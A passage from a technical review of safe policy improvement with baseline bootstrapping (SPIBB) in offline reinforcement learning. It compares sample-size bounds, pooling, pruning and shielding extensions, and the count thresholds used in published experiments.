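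A second theorem, for the full algorithms, uses the error function with 2^|S|. It requires the assumption that the expected error bound at the next state-action pair is at most κ times the bound at the current pair, for some κ below 1/γ.

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues found that this assumption fails in ordinary situations. Suppose a state's only action leads to four final states with equal probability. If the data contain 1,000 records of that action, each final state has about 250, so its error bound is twice as large as the first state's. The assumption would need κ = 2, but at γ = 0.95 it allows only values below 1.06. With two final states, the ratio is at least √2, which is too high for any γ above about 0.71. In tests on randomly generated processes, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of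 baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption at any γ above 0.6.

Scholl and colleagues also found a fault in the derivation of e_Q. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a mean of independent, bounded numbers. The baseline's value in the estimated model is not such a mean, because it depends on the estimates at all later pairs, including those with few records. They replaced this value with the mean of the returns recorded after each occurrence of the pair. Their corrected algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps a second running budget to ensure that the policy stays advantageous by these recorded returns. Theorem 1 then applies if the returns are independent.

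The 2022 paper prints 2^|A| in the other error function where Nadjahi and colleagues have 2^|S|, but the corrected algorithm's guarantee doesn't use that function.

### Leaving out one state

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the term 2^|S| without restricting the choice of policies. Their setting is Basic RL with equal counts everywhere, because a simulator supplies N samples of every state-action pair. The rewards are known, the learner computes the best policy in the estimated model, and the loss is measured relative to the optimal policy.

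Their argument starts from the fact that the records from a state s affect the values of other states only through the value of s itself. Once that number is known, the rest of the calculation doesn't need those records. The proof uses this as follows:

1. Choose a state s and a number u. In the estimated model, replace s by a state that the agent can never leave and that pays (1−γ)·u at every step, so that it is worth exactly u. At γ = 0.95, a payment of 0.03 per step gives a value of 0.6.
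2. Compute the optimal values in this altered model. They are independent of the records from s, because the model no longer uses them. Concentration inequalities therefore apply to the expected next value after any action in s.
3. If u equals the value that s had in the estimated model, the altered model has the same optimal values as the unaltered one.
4. That particular u depends on the records from s, so choosing it directly would bring the dependence back. The proof instead fixes a grid of candidates for u and makes the bound hold for all of them.
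5. Changing u by some amount changes no state's value by more than that amount. The candidate nearest to the right u therefore gives almost the right values everywhere.

Statisticians call this a leave-one-out argument. It replaces the list of possible policies with a short list of numbers for each state. Agarwal and colleagues use 1/(1−γ)² candidates, which is 400 at γ = 0.95 and adds only 6.0 to the logarithm. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses N + 1 candidates, which adds about 16 when N is 10 million. Neither addition depends directly on the number of states.

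Other researchers have since adapted the construction. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (2021) applies it to linear transition models, and *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) applies it to recorded data with average rather than discounted rewards.

### Why errors can't be large at every step

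In the SPIBB proof, errors that recur at every step contribute a factor of 1/(1−γ)² to the required count. Agarwal and colleagues reduce this factor to 1/(1−γ).

They use Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the values, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses only their range. The error in an expected next value is then proportional to the standard deviation of that value divided by √N, apart from a smaller term.

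This standard deviation can be large at some steps but not at all of them, because each step's uncertainty about the next value adds to the variance of the whole return, and a return between 0 and V_max has limited variance. Suppose V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, which corresponds roughly to a run of 20 steps. If each step contributes equally to a total variance of at most 1, each has a standard deviation of at most 1/√20. The 20 standard deviations then add up to at most √20, or about 4.5, instead of 20. The lemma in the paper gives 6.3. The required count grows with the square of this sum.

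For rewards between 0 and 1 and an allowed loss of ε, the theorem asks for

N ≥ c·γ·log( c·|S|·|A| / ((1−γ)·δ) ) / ( (1−γ)³·ε² )

samples of every pair, where c is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. Values can then be as large as 1/(1−γ). Rescaling them to V_max = 1 replaces ε by ζ/(1−γ), and the factor 1/((1−γ)³ε²) becomes 1/((1−γ)ζ²). The theorem covers losses up to √(1−γ) on this scale, which is 0.22 at γ = 0.95, so it includes ζ = 0.1.

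The conversion assumes that no single reward exceeds (1−γ)·V_max, or 0.05 in the example. The 25-square grid violates this assumption because its only reward is 1. As stated, the theorem therefore gives a factor of 800,000 for the grid instead of 2,000. However, the variance argument requires only a bound on the whole return, so it probably supports the smaller figure.

### Where the gap between 100 million and 2,000 comes from

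The next table starts from the SPIBB threshold for 100 states, four actions, ζ = δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, and changes one part of the formula at a time. The intermediate values illustrate the size of each part and are not proven thresholds.

| Change | Reduction factor | Records per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 formula | | 100 million |
| Logarithm without 2^\|S\| | 8.7 | 11.5 million |
| 1/(1−γ) instead of 1/(1−γ)² | 20 | 575,000 |
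| Constant of 1 instead of 32 | 32 | 18,000 |
| No logarithm | 9.0 | 2,000 |

1.28 million is 640 times 2,000, which is a factor of 20 from the horizon multiplied by a factor of 32 from the constant. The factor of 20 reflects a better proof, but the factor of 32 comes only from setting the constant to 1, which is arbitrary because a statement about the order of growth doesn't specify a constant.

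The constant gets worse. The explicit numbers in the main term of the proof by Agarwal and colleagues amount to a constant of about 64 and a logarithm of 13.4. For the same example, this gives roughly 1.5 million samples per pair, before adding smaller terms whose constants the paper doesn't specify. That is still far below 100 million, but it is 750 times the headline figure.

Earlier proofs reached the same rate only for much larger data sets. According to *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a 2013 result by Azar and others required at least about |S|²·|A|/(1−γ)² samples in total, or 40,000 per pair with 100 states. Leave-one-out arguments lowered this minimum to about 1/(1−γ)² samples per pair, or 400, and Chen and colleagues state a version that needs only about 1/(1−γ), or 20. These figures also omit constants and logarithms.

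### What no method can improve on

A matching lower bound shows that the rate can't be improved. Chen and colleagues illustrate the bound with a process that has two states and one action. The agent receives a reward at each step in the first state, stays there with probability p, and otherwise moves permanently to a second state that gives no reward. When p is close to 1, a small difference in p changes the value considerably, but p must be estimated from data containing few transitions to the second state.

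At γ = 0.95 and an allowed error of 0.03, their construction compares two processes, one with p = 0.9825 and the other with p = 0.9884. Their values are 0.75 and 0.82 when V_max is 1, so a learner that estimates the value to within 0.03 must be able to tell them apart. Doing so with 90% reliability takes about 2,700 records, by a normal approximation. The bound with the explicit constant from their proof is much weaker and rules out only counts up to 66. At the same loss, the constants from Agarwal and colleagues' main term give about 17 million for 100 states. The theory therefore determines how the requirement grows but leaves a wide range for its size.

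Under the general lower bound, any learner with fewer than a small constant times log(|S||A|)/((1−γ)ζ²) samples per pair has at least a 25% chance of missing the target in some process. As stated, the bound covers only losses below 1/32 of V_max, so ζ = 0.1 is outside its range. Chen and colleagues remark that the 2013 proof extends to larger losses, up to some constant fraction of V_max.

This lower bound applies to finding a nearly optimal policy. Safety alone requires no data, because a learner can simply return the baseline. But SPIBB also guarantees a policy within the error term of the best one that obeys the copying rule. When every pair is free, the best policy that obeys the rule is the best policy overall, so the lower bound applies to this second guarantee.

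### From a simulator to recorded data

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the leave-one-out argument to a fixed data set with uneven counts. Their algorithm has no threshold and doesn't copy a baseline. It computes values in the estimated model but subtracts a penalty for each state-action pair. The penalty is larger when the pair has few records or when the values of its successor states vary widely, so the algorithm is less likely to choose actions with little support in the data.

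The total number of records it needs is of the order of

|S|·C / ( (1−γ)³·ε² )

where C measures how poorly the data cover the optimal policy. If the optimal policy visits some pair four times as often as the data do, and no pair exceeds that ratio, C is 4. With 100 states and the same rescaling as before, this gives 800,000 records in total, or an average of 2,000 for each of the 400 pairs. Penalties based on Hoeffding's inequality had led to a requirement larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 400 at γ = 0.95.

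Constants matter even more here. Chen and colleagues give a version of the proof whose loss bound has a factor of 140 in front of the square root and a constant of at least 8 inside it. Multiplying the average of 2,000 records per pair by 140 squared and by 8 gives more than 300 million, before including the logarithm. With these constants, the proof gives a weaker guarantee in the example than the SPIBB formula does, despite having the optimal rate.

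Li and colleagues measure the loss against the optimal policy, and their theorem does not cover baseline bootstrapping. In 2025, Engelen and colleagues still regarded the two-successor beta bound as the best available, which suggests that a leave-one-out version was not generally known to SPIBB researchers.

Such a version would have to deal with the bootstrapped pairs. The baseline's own performance is easier to handle, since its true values are fixed in advance. The new policy is harder because an option in the SPIBB proof may pass through many states. Leaving out a single state makes the values independent of the records from that state, but the option's outcome also depends on records from other states. The counts also decide which pairs are free, and in a recorded run the counts depend on earlier outcomes. Chen and colleagues avoid this last difficulty by assuming independently drawn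 transitions. If these problems can be solved, the result could also replace the two-successor bound, whose published proof has a gap.

### Sharper intervals for single probabilities

Another approach still estimates individual transition probabilities but tries to learn more from the same data. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) studies this for statistical model checking, where a program samples a process with unknown probabilities to verify some property, such as the chance of reaching a goal. The usual method there divides the failure probability evenly among all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each.

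They illustrate it with a die. If a one never comes up in five throws, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 puts its probability between 0 and 0.55. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method in their survey, calculates exactly which probabilities are compatible with the observed count and lowers the upper limit to 0.45. The relative gain is larger when an outcome is rare. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 tries, the upper limit is 0.039 with Hoeffding and 0.003 with Clopper–Pearson.

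In experiments by Meggendorfer and colleagues, better intervals and structural knowledge of the process together reduced the number of samples required by up to two orders of magnitude. They state that the methods also work on a fixed data set and could help other learning algorithms that estimate transition probabilities, including the one in the 2023 paper on SPIBB.

A fixed count threshold gains little from this, because it must also cover an even split of the records, where the methods differ least. With 500 occurrences in 1,000 tries, the error bound is 0.039 under Hoeffding's inequality and 0.026 under the Clopper–Pearson interval, so Clopper–Pearson needs about half as many records for the same error. The two-successor beta bound already includes a similar reduction. To benefit from rare outcomes as well, SPIBB would have to use the width of a pair's intervals, instead of its count,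 to decide whether the pair is free.

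## Can knowledge about the environment replace samples?

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the total data needed, mainly by changing the count that SPIBB compares with the threshold. If a user knows that many state-action pairs follow the same unknown probabilities, the learner can pool their records. If a user knows which transitions are possible, the learner can discard some actions before using any data. For a loss of 0.1 at 90% confidence, the required threshold stays in the millions, but the 25-square grid may need that many samples only once rather than for each of its 100 state-action pairs.

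### Counting tied pairs together

Engelen and colleagues describe such knowledge with a parametric Markov decision process. Each transition has a formula as its label, such as p or 1 − p, and the same variable can occur in many labels. The learner knows the labels but not the values of the variables. For example, an engineer may know that a robot component fails with the same probability in many situations, without knowing that probability.

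Their method, parametric SPIBB, sorts the state-action pairs into classes. Two pairs belong to the same class if their possible outcomes carry the same set of labels. The estimate then uses totals for the whole class:

P̂(s′|s,a) = (records in the class whose outcome has the label of s′) / (all records in the class)

A pair stays bootstrapped only if its class has fewer than N∧ records in total.

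Suppose ten state-action pairs share one unknown probability of success and have 8 records each. With a threshold of 20, ordinary SPIBB bootstraps all ten. Parametric SPIBB pools their 80 records, so it bootstraps none. If 60 of the 80 records are successes, the estimate for every pair is 0.75. When the true probability is 0.75, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.15 with 8 records to 0.05 with 80.

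A pair can become free without any records of its own, so Parametric SPIBB may improve on the baseline even in a state where the baseline always takes the same action.

Two state-action pairs can be pooled only if their labels match exactly for every outcome. Suppose one action succeeds with probability x, another succeeds with probability y, and a third has three outcomes with probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y. If every recorded try of the first two succeeded, the estimates of x and y are both 1, and the third action's last outcome would get a probability of −1. Engelen and colleagues therefore don't pool the third action with the other two. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) also requires exact equality, but it pools the counts of single transitions that have the same formula and assigns each formula an interval of possible probabilities instead of one estimate. Before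 pooling was used in SPIBB, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploiting State-Action Equivalence* (2019) combined observations from equivalent pairs to get smaller confidence sets.

Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, assume that a state consists of several features and that the user knows which features influence which. Their method keeps a count for each feature's next value and frees a pair when all of these counts are high enough. In a row of three rooms, the first room's next temperature doesn't depend on the third room, so its count includes records with any temperature there. The middle room's next temperature depends on all three rooms, so its count includes only the pair's own records, and the pair still needs enough of those to meet that room's threshold. In the bound, the number of distributions to estimate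 replaces |S|·|A|, and 2^d replaces 2^|S|, where d is the number of values a feature can take. But the bound is also multiplied by the square of the number of features, because their errors add up. With ten temperatures per room and four actions, there are 1,000 states and 4,800 distributions. At ζ = δ = 0.1, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, the threshold falls from about 900 million to about 200 million. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, also by Simão and Spaan, covers the case where the user doesn't know the structure beforehand.

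### The same threshold, but fewer records in total

To find the threshold for a given loss, Engelen and colleagues run the same binary search as Wienhöft and colleagues on the two-successor beta bound, whose published proof has a gap. The failure probability for each end of an interval is

δ_T = δ / (2·|S|²·|A|²)

This formula doesn't depend on the labels, so the threshold for the grid is still about 12.5 million at ζ = δ = 0.1. Freeing the 100 pairs separately would take at least 1.25 billion recorded steps, but 12.5 million are enough if all 100 belong to one class.

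The labels could also lower the threshold, although the paper doesn't use them for this. If one unknown probability governs every move, only one estimate can be wrong, so δ doesn't have to be divided among the pairs. The same calculation then gives about 1.7 million records. The gap in the two-successor proof doesn't matter here, because all pairs become free together and depend on the same well-sampled probability.

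### Free pairs with few records of their own

Engelen and colleagues argue that pooling leaves SPIBB's correctness proof unchanged because it only merges identical experiments. This is true of a single step, but the options in the 2019 proof can last several steps, and the proof requires N∧ recorded trajectory segments for each option, all starting in the same state. Pooled records don't meet this requirement because they come from other states, where different steps follow.

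Suppose action a in state s has the same label as pairs with millions of records, but only one record of its own. Action a leads to a state x, where the baseline always takes an action b whose labels no other pair shares. The outcome of b is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and in its only record the outcome was worth 1. Another free action in s is reliably worth 0.5. Pooling makes a free, and x has value 1 in the estimated model. The new policy therefore always takes a, whose true value is 0.1.

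Under the ordinary rule, a becomes free only after N∧ tries in s, and each try also produces a record of b. With pooling, a higher threshold gives no protection if the class has enough records elsewhere. The loss formula therefore doesn't hold for parametric SPIBB in general, and the factored method has the same weakness. The formula does hold when all pairs are free, as on the grid with one shared probability.

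### If the tie is wrong

If the user ties pairs that differ, more data won't correct the error. Suppose nine of the ten pairs in the earlier example succeed with probability 0.9 and the tenth with probability 0.1. With equal counts, the pooled estimate approaches 0.82 for all ten. Ordinary SPIBB would have copied the baseline at the tenth pair, which has only 8 records, but the pooled count of 80 lets the algorithm depart from the baseline there, using an estimate that is too high by about 0.72.

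Small differences between transition probabilities also matter if the guarantee is to be tight. The three wrong directions are equally likely in the Gridworld benchmark of Engelen and colleagues, but in the 2019 grid a move goes backwards with probability 0.05 and to each side with probability 0.10. A learner that assumed equal probabilities in the 2019 grid would estimate all three at about 0.083, leaving an L1 error of 0.067 however many records it had. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 allows an L1 error of only 0.00125.

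The records can reveal a gross mistake, like the one involving the tenth pair, but they can't confirm a tie to the required precision. Showing that two probabilities agree to within 0.000625 takes hundreds of thousands of records for each pair, and pooling was supposed to make that many records unnecessary. Knowledge of the tie therefore has to come from another source, such as the design of the machine.

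### Discarding actions before learning

Engelen and colleagues also prune some actions without using any data. For this, the learner needs the rewards and the possible successors of each pair, but no probabilities. The method treats the process as a game against nature and computes two values for each state. The antagonistic value assumes that the worst possible successor always follows, and the cooperative value assumes the best:

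aVal(s) = max over a, min over s′ of [ R(s,a) + γ·aVal(s′) ]

cVal(s) = max over a, max over s′ of [ R(s,a) + γ·cVal(s′) ]

If an action's best outcome is worth less than aVal(s), an optimal policy never takes it, whatever the true probabilities are. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can guarantee a value of at least 0, while another action leads to one of two states worth at most −191 and −195. At γ = 0.95, that action is worth at most about −182, so the method prunes it.

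The new policy then doesn't have to copy the baseline's probability for the pruned action, even if the action never appears in the data. But the theorem compares the pruned action with the best play available, and the policy may move the probability to a worse action. If one action guarantees 0, a second is always worth −5, and a third could be worth anything from −100 to 100, the method prunes the second. If the policy splits that action's probability equally between the other two and the third is really worth −100, that probability earns an average of −50 instead of −5.

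A stronger version of pruning also uses the labels. Suppose two actions lead to the same good or bad state, but one succeeds with probability p and the other with p². The first is better whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, but the game can't be used to tell which is better because their best and worst outcomes are identical. Checking such conditions requires a solver for systems of polynomial constraints. On the grid, the solver Z3 took six hours to establish that a single pair could not be pruned, and cvc5 had no answer after twelve. The researchers concluded that this version is infeasible at present.

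### Tests on five benchmarks

The remaining experiments compare ordinary SPIBB with versions that use pooling, pruning or both. The researchers repeated them with 1,024 random seeds and a threshold of 200, and ran Rock-Paper-Scissors again with a threshold of 1,000.

| Benchmark | States | Actions | Parameters | Pooling has an effect | Pruning has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | yes | no |
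| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | yes | no |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | no | yes |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | yes | no |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | yes | yes |

Pooling reduced the data needed on Gridworld and Rock-Paper-Scissors by a factor of more than 100. Pruning reduced it by a factor of about 100 on Pac-Man and Taxi, and combining the two worked best on Taxi.

However, pooling made the worst runs worse on Taxi, Resource Gathering and Rock-Paper-Scissors, where some learned policies fell further below the baseline than they did without pooling. Engelen and colleagues explain that a wrong estimate now affects many pairs at once. These results contradict their earlier statement that parametric SPIBB is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the ordinary method. Having more free pairs guarantees a better policy only within a given estimated model.

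In a Rock-Paper-Scissors example, the agent plays 20 rounds against an opponent whose choice depends on the agent's previous move. After the agent has played rock, the opponent plays paper with probability 0.4 and rock or scissors with probability 0.3 each, so scissors is the best reply. The nine parameters divide the pairs into three classes, one for each previous move. About 600 rounds, spread evenly across the classes, give each class 200 records, whereas freeing all pairs separately would take several hundred thousand rounds.

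With exactly 200 records, chance makes some other reply look better than scissors in about one in six data sets. The policy then makes the same mistake in every state that follows a rock. With 1,000 records, the probability of this error is about 1%. This calculation fits the reported result that the higher threshold suppressed the losses while keeping most of the savings.

Engelen and colleagues also point out that all observed losses stay within the theoretical bound ζ. At δ = 0.05, ζ is 41.36 for Rock-Paper-Scissors with a threshold of 200 and 19.09 with a threshold of 1,000. Both bounds are vacuous, because no reply to this opponent gains or loses more than 0.1 per round on average. Expected scores therefore lie between about −2 and 2, and no policy can score more than about 4 below another. For Taxi, ζ is about 2,895, while the mean scores that Simão and Spaan report for their version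 of the problem, with 50 recorded runs, lie between −26 and 6.

### Forbidding actions that may be unsafe

Pruning discards actions that are certainly not worth taking. Galesloot and colleagues also forbid actions that may pay well but that the data can't show to be safe. The user names the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. From these and the records, the method builds a shield, which is a list of allowed actions for each state:

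1. Around each estimated transition probability, it places an interval that extends √( log(2/δ_T) / (2·N(s,a)) ) to either side. Here δ_T is the total failure probability, 0.1 in the experiments, divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. For each action, it computes the probability of reaching a target before any unsafe state, assuming the safest possible play afterwards and the worst transition probabilities within the intervals.
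3. It allows the action if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is a chosen tolerance for risk.
4. It takes the baseline's probability for forbidden actions and spreads it equally over the allowed ones. SPIBB then uses this shielded baseline and treats every forbidden pair as bootstrapped, whatever its count.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 0.9 over the intervals, that an allowed action leaves a chance of at least 1 − θ of reaching a target safely. SPIBB alone gives no such guarantee.

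The guarantee applies to each action, not to a whole run. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent in its current state, which has a safe route to the target. At θ = 0.2, the shield allows this action every time. A policy that takes it 20 times avoids the unsafe state with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Galesloot and colleagues state that they ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable.

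Shielding also weakens the guarantee of improvement, which is now relative to the shielded baseline. The 2019 proof also requires the data to come from the policy that SPIBB copies, but here SPIBB copies the shielded baseline and the data come from the original one. If the shield shifts much probability to an action with few records, the count threshold no longer limits the damage from a bad estimate.

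Galesloot and colleagues set N∧ to 7 in their experiments on Wet Chicken and to 3 in those on randomly generated processes, the grid game Frozen Lake and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. These values are far too low to give a meaningful bound on the loss. The tolerance θ was 0.01 for Pacman and 0.2 elsewhere. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and also report the mean of the ten worst runs.

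With little data, shielding improved both the average and the worst runs. On Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run at every data size. On Frozen Lake with small data sets, both methods learned policies that missed the goal, but the ordinary SPIBB policies also took unsafe actions, while the shielded policies almost never scored below zero. With large data sets, the two methods performed about equally.

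The formal guarantee can explain little of this gain. The random processes have 50 states, four actions and four successors per action, for a total of 800 transitions. With four or fewer records per pair, the intervals extend by more than 1 to each side and so exclude nothing, and narrowing them to 0.1 on each side takes about 480 records per pair. Such wide intervals may leave a state with no action that passes the safety test. The method then allows the action that comes closest to passing, along with any others within a small margin, but the theorem assumes that every state has an action that passes.

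The advantage with few records therefore comes mostly from knowing the unsafe states and the possible transitions, which ordinary SPIBB doesn't use. Galesloot and colleagues attribute part of it to the shielded baseline being a safer fallback. They chose θ to suit small data sets and kept it fixed. As the data grow, the intervals narrow and the shield allows more actions. On some benchmarks, the shielded baseline then performs worse.

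## What happens in experiments when the threshold is raised or lowered?

Published experiments with SPIBB use thresholds between 3 and 1,000, and the proven guarantee is vacuous throughout this range. Raising the threshold makes bad policies rarer, but the algorithm then needs more data before it improves on the baseline. In the 2019 experiments, thresholds of 10 to 20 usually kept even the worst policies near or above the baseline's performance. The best threshold depends on how much data there is, which policy collected it, and how good the baseline is.

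### How the experiments measure safety

Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on small processes 100,000 times. Each time, they generated new data sets, ran SPIBB with every threshold, and evaluated the resulting policies in the true process with γ = 0.95. The data sets contained 10 to 2,000 runs from start to goal, or up to 10,000 on the 25-square grid.

The experiments report both the mean over all repetitions and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean over the worst ones. With 100,000 repetitions, the 1% CVaR is the mean of the 1,000 worst results. If this mean is at least as high as the baseline's performance, the best of those 1,000 results must be too, and the other 99,000 are at least as good as that one. At least 99% of the policies are then no worse than the baseline, which satisfies the goal formula with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.01. A CVaR below the baseline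 doesn't show that the goal was missed, because a few catastrophic policies can pull it down even if far fewer than 1% of all policies fail.

To make different processes comparable, they also rescale performance so that the baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1:

score = ( ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ) / ( ρ(π*, M) − ρ(π_b, M) )

Here π* is the best policy. On the grid, the baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6, so a policy with a performance of 0.5 scores 0.5 and one with a performance of 0.3 scores −0.5.

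### Thresholds from 5 to 100 on the grid

Both variants of SPIBB became more conservative on the grid as the threshold rose. Their 1% CVaR stayed at or above the baseline's performance, except that Π_b-SPIBB, the variant with the proven guarantee, was slightly unsafe with a low threshold and data sets of 10 runs. At a threshold of 20, both variants were safe and still came close to the optimum on large data sets. Π_≤b-SPIBB, which can also reduce the probability of rare actions, did better than Π_b-SPIBB despite having no guarantee.

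Ten runs contain only around 200 records, or about two for each state-action pair, because a performance of 0.4 corresponds to a reward after about 18 steps (0.95^18 is about 0.40). Only the baseline's most frequent moves reach a count of 5, and SPIBB estimates their outcomes from very few tries. At a threshold of 100, SPIBB would almost always return the baseline from the same data.

The mean performance of Basic RL, which has no threshold, did not rise steadily with the amount of data. One likely reason is that Basic RL avoided actions with no records, but with somewhat more data, many of these actions had one or two records, and a lucky outcome could then make Basic RL overestimate them.

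### When another policy collects the data

SPIBB's proof requires data collected with the baseline. To test how much this matters in practice, Laroche and colleagues collected data on the same grid with a policy that picks each of the four actions with equal probability. SPIBB still copied the original baseline at the bootstrapped pairs.

Neither variant was completely safe with thresholds up to 10 and data sets of at most 20 runs, probably because several actions in a state now reach the threshold at about the same time, each with barely enough records. SPIBB can change the policy in a state only when at least two actions there are free. With data from the baseline, the second free action usually appears much later, when the state has many more records.

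Basic RL, by contrast, was safe with 100 or more runs, and its mean performance no longer fell as the data sets grew. With random exploration, no action stays rare for long, so Basic RL has fewer lucky results to exploit. Both SPIBB variants, using a threshold of 20, still clearly outperformed the other methods in this experiment.

With randomly collected data, Π_≤b-SPIBB lost its advantage and did slightly worse than Π_b-SPIBB. The baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so when it collects the data, a low count suggests that an action is bad, and dropping rare actions is likely to help. In randomly collected data, a low count is unrelated to an action's quality.

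### Weak and strong baselines

The second series of experiments used a new, randomly generated process in each repetition. According to the main text of the 2019 paper, these processes have 50 states, four actions, and four possible successors for each state-action pair. (An appendix gives 25 states, but Nadjahi and colleagues confirm 50.) The only reward is 1 for reaching the final state, which the generator chooses to be the hardest to reach.

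A setting η between 0.1 and 0.9 fixes the quality of the baseline:

ρ(π_b, M) = η · ρ(π*, M) + (1 − η) · ρ(π_u, M)

where π_u picks all actions with equal probability. To construct the baseline, the researchers start with a softened version of the best policy, which favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. They then choose states at random and move a probability of 0.1 from the best action to another one, until performance has fallen to the chosen level.

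With η = 0.1, the baseline is hardly better than random. Basic RL and the method of Petrik and colleagues, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, had the best mean performance and were the safest. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 was too conservative on small data sets and caught up on larger ones. It copies the baseline on every state-action pair below the threshold, so it keeps the baseline's mistakes there instead of improving on them.

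With η = 0.9, the order of the means changed, with Π_≤b-SPIBB first, followed by the penalty method, Π_b-SPIBB and Basic RL. The differences in the 1% CVaR mattered more, because only the SPIBB variants avoided serious losses. When Laroche and colleagues varied the threshold of Π_≤b-SPIBB at the same η, the lowest thresholds were slightly unsafe, while higher ones were safe throughout and still allowed some improvement.

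The rescaled scores make losses against a strong baseline look larger than they are. The best policy in these random processes performs at about 0.6 on average. At η = 0.9, the baseline is therefore at most about 0.06 below the best policy, and a score of −0.5 means a loss of at most 0.03. At η = 0.1, the same score could mean a loss of up to 0.27.

These experiments also pool the failures from many processes, whereas a guarantee over data sets must hold for each process separately. Suppose SPIBB always failed on a certain process, but the generator produced that process only once in 10,000 repetitions. Those failures would make up 1% of the runs in the 1% CVaR, and the other 99% could easily hide them.

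### How 10 became a common choice

Nadjahi and colleagues searched for a good threshold on the random processes before they compared SPIBB with Soft-SPIBB, their version that limits changes to uncertain actions instead of forbidding them. They found that the mean improved as safety declined, and chose 10 because it "seems to offer the best compromise". They also chose it because Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB in both mean and safety at this setting, which makes 10 convenient for the comparison but doesn't show that it suits other tasks.

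They ran this search on the original random processes. For the main comparison, they added a second goal that was easier to reach and that the baseline had not been built to find. Basic RL and the penalty method now had the best means even at η = 0.9, although they still failed in the worst runs. With the second goal, caution meant giving up more, because even a baseline that was strong by its original measure could miss a large improvement that was learnable from the data.

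Scholl and colleagues ran a grid search over every method's settings, testing each combination in 10,000 repetitions. For both SPIBB variants they chose a threshold of 10 on the random processes and 7 on Wet Chicken, the problem of keeping a boat near a waterfall. Their Wet Chicken baseline steers towards the middle of the river but picks one of the five actions at random in 10% of steps. An action that it takes only by chance therefore has a probability of 0.02 and reaches 7 records after about 350 visits to the state.

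On the random processes, the two SPIBB variants had some of the lowest means of the methods tested at η = 0.9. But they did very well in the 1% CVaR on small data sets, where the methods that penalise uncertain actions did poorly. On Wet Chicken, SPIBB had good means, and only the penalty method of Petrik and colleagues had a higher mean than the SPIBB family.

R-MIN, one of the competing methods, also has a count threshold, which the grid search set to 3. Below the threshold, R-MIN gives an action the lowest possible value instead of copying the baseline. It performed very badly on both problems when there was little data. If nearly every action is below the threshold, R-MIN has almost nothing to choose from, while SPIBB can still follow the baseline. A threshold therefore offers little protection without a good policy to fall back on.

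Laroche and colleagues tested a version for neural networks that replaces exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. On a simulated helicopter task, thresholds of 1 or more improved mean performance, and thresholds of 8 or more also improved performance in the worst 10% of runs.

The next table lists thresholds from published experiments, including the later ones on pooled records and shielding.

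| Researchers | Task | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | 25-square grid | 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 |
| Laroche and colleagues | random processes | 10, with further results for 7, 15, 30 and 70 |
| Nadjahi and colleagues | random processes | 10 |
| Scholl and colleagues | random processes | 10 |
| Scholl and colleagues | Wet Chicken | 7 |
| Engelen and colleagues | five benchmarks | 200, and 1,000 in one repeated test |
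| Galesloot and colleagues | Wet Chicken | 7 |
| Galesloot and colleagues | random processes, Frozen Lake, Pacman | 3 |

For a random process with 50 states, the 2019 formula requires about 55 million records per free pair at ζ = δ = 0.1 and V_max = 1. The usual threshold is 10, about 5.5 million times smaller.

### Why small thresholds can work

Suppose that two free actions in a state succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that both have the same number of records. SPIBB makes a mistake if the worse action has more recorded successes. The probability of this falls quickly as the count rises:

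| Records for each action | Probability that the worse action looks better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | about 7% |
| 50 | about 1.6% |
| 100 | about 0.15% |

If the probabilities of success were 0.51 and 0.49, the worse action would look better in the records far more often, but choosing it would lower the probability of success by only 0.02. A few dozen records are often enough to avoid a serious loss, because large differences between actions are easy to detect and missing a small one does little harm.

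The proof can't rely on this, because it also has to cover processes in which errors at many successive steps all favour the new policy. Such processes would need a much higher threshold than the grid does, and the benchmark results don't show how common they are in practice.

### Rerunning SPIBB with converted thresholds

In their 2023 experiments, Wienhöft and colleagues ran SPIBB with a threshold set by hand, then with the smaller thresholds that give the same loss ζ under their Weissman-based and beta bounds.

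They did this for three starting thresholds on each of three benchmarks:

- The 25-square grid, with the baseline from 2019.
- Wet Chicken, also with 25 states. The baseline came from Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, with a rule that favours actions with higher values but leaves some chance for the others.
- Resource Gathering, with 376 states. The baseline was the optimal policy, changed so that it takes each non-optimal action with probability 0.00001.

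For each data set size, the reported results are the mean, the 10% CVaR and the 1% CVaR over 1,000 runs. The 1% CVaR is therefore the average of only the ten worst runs.

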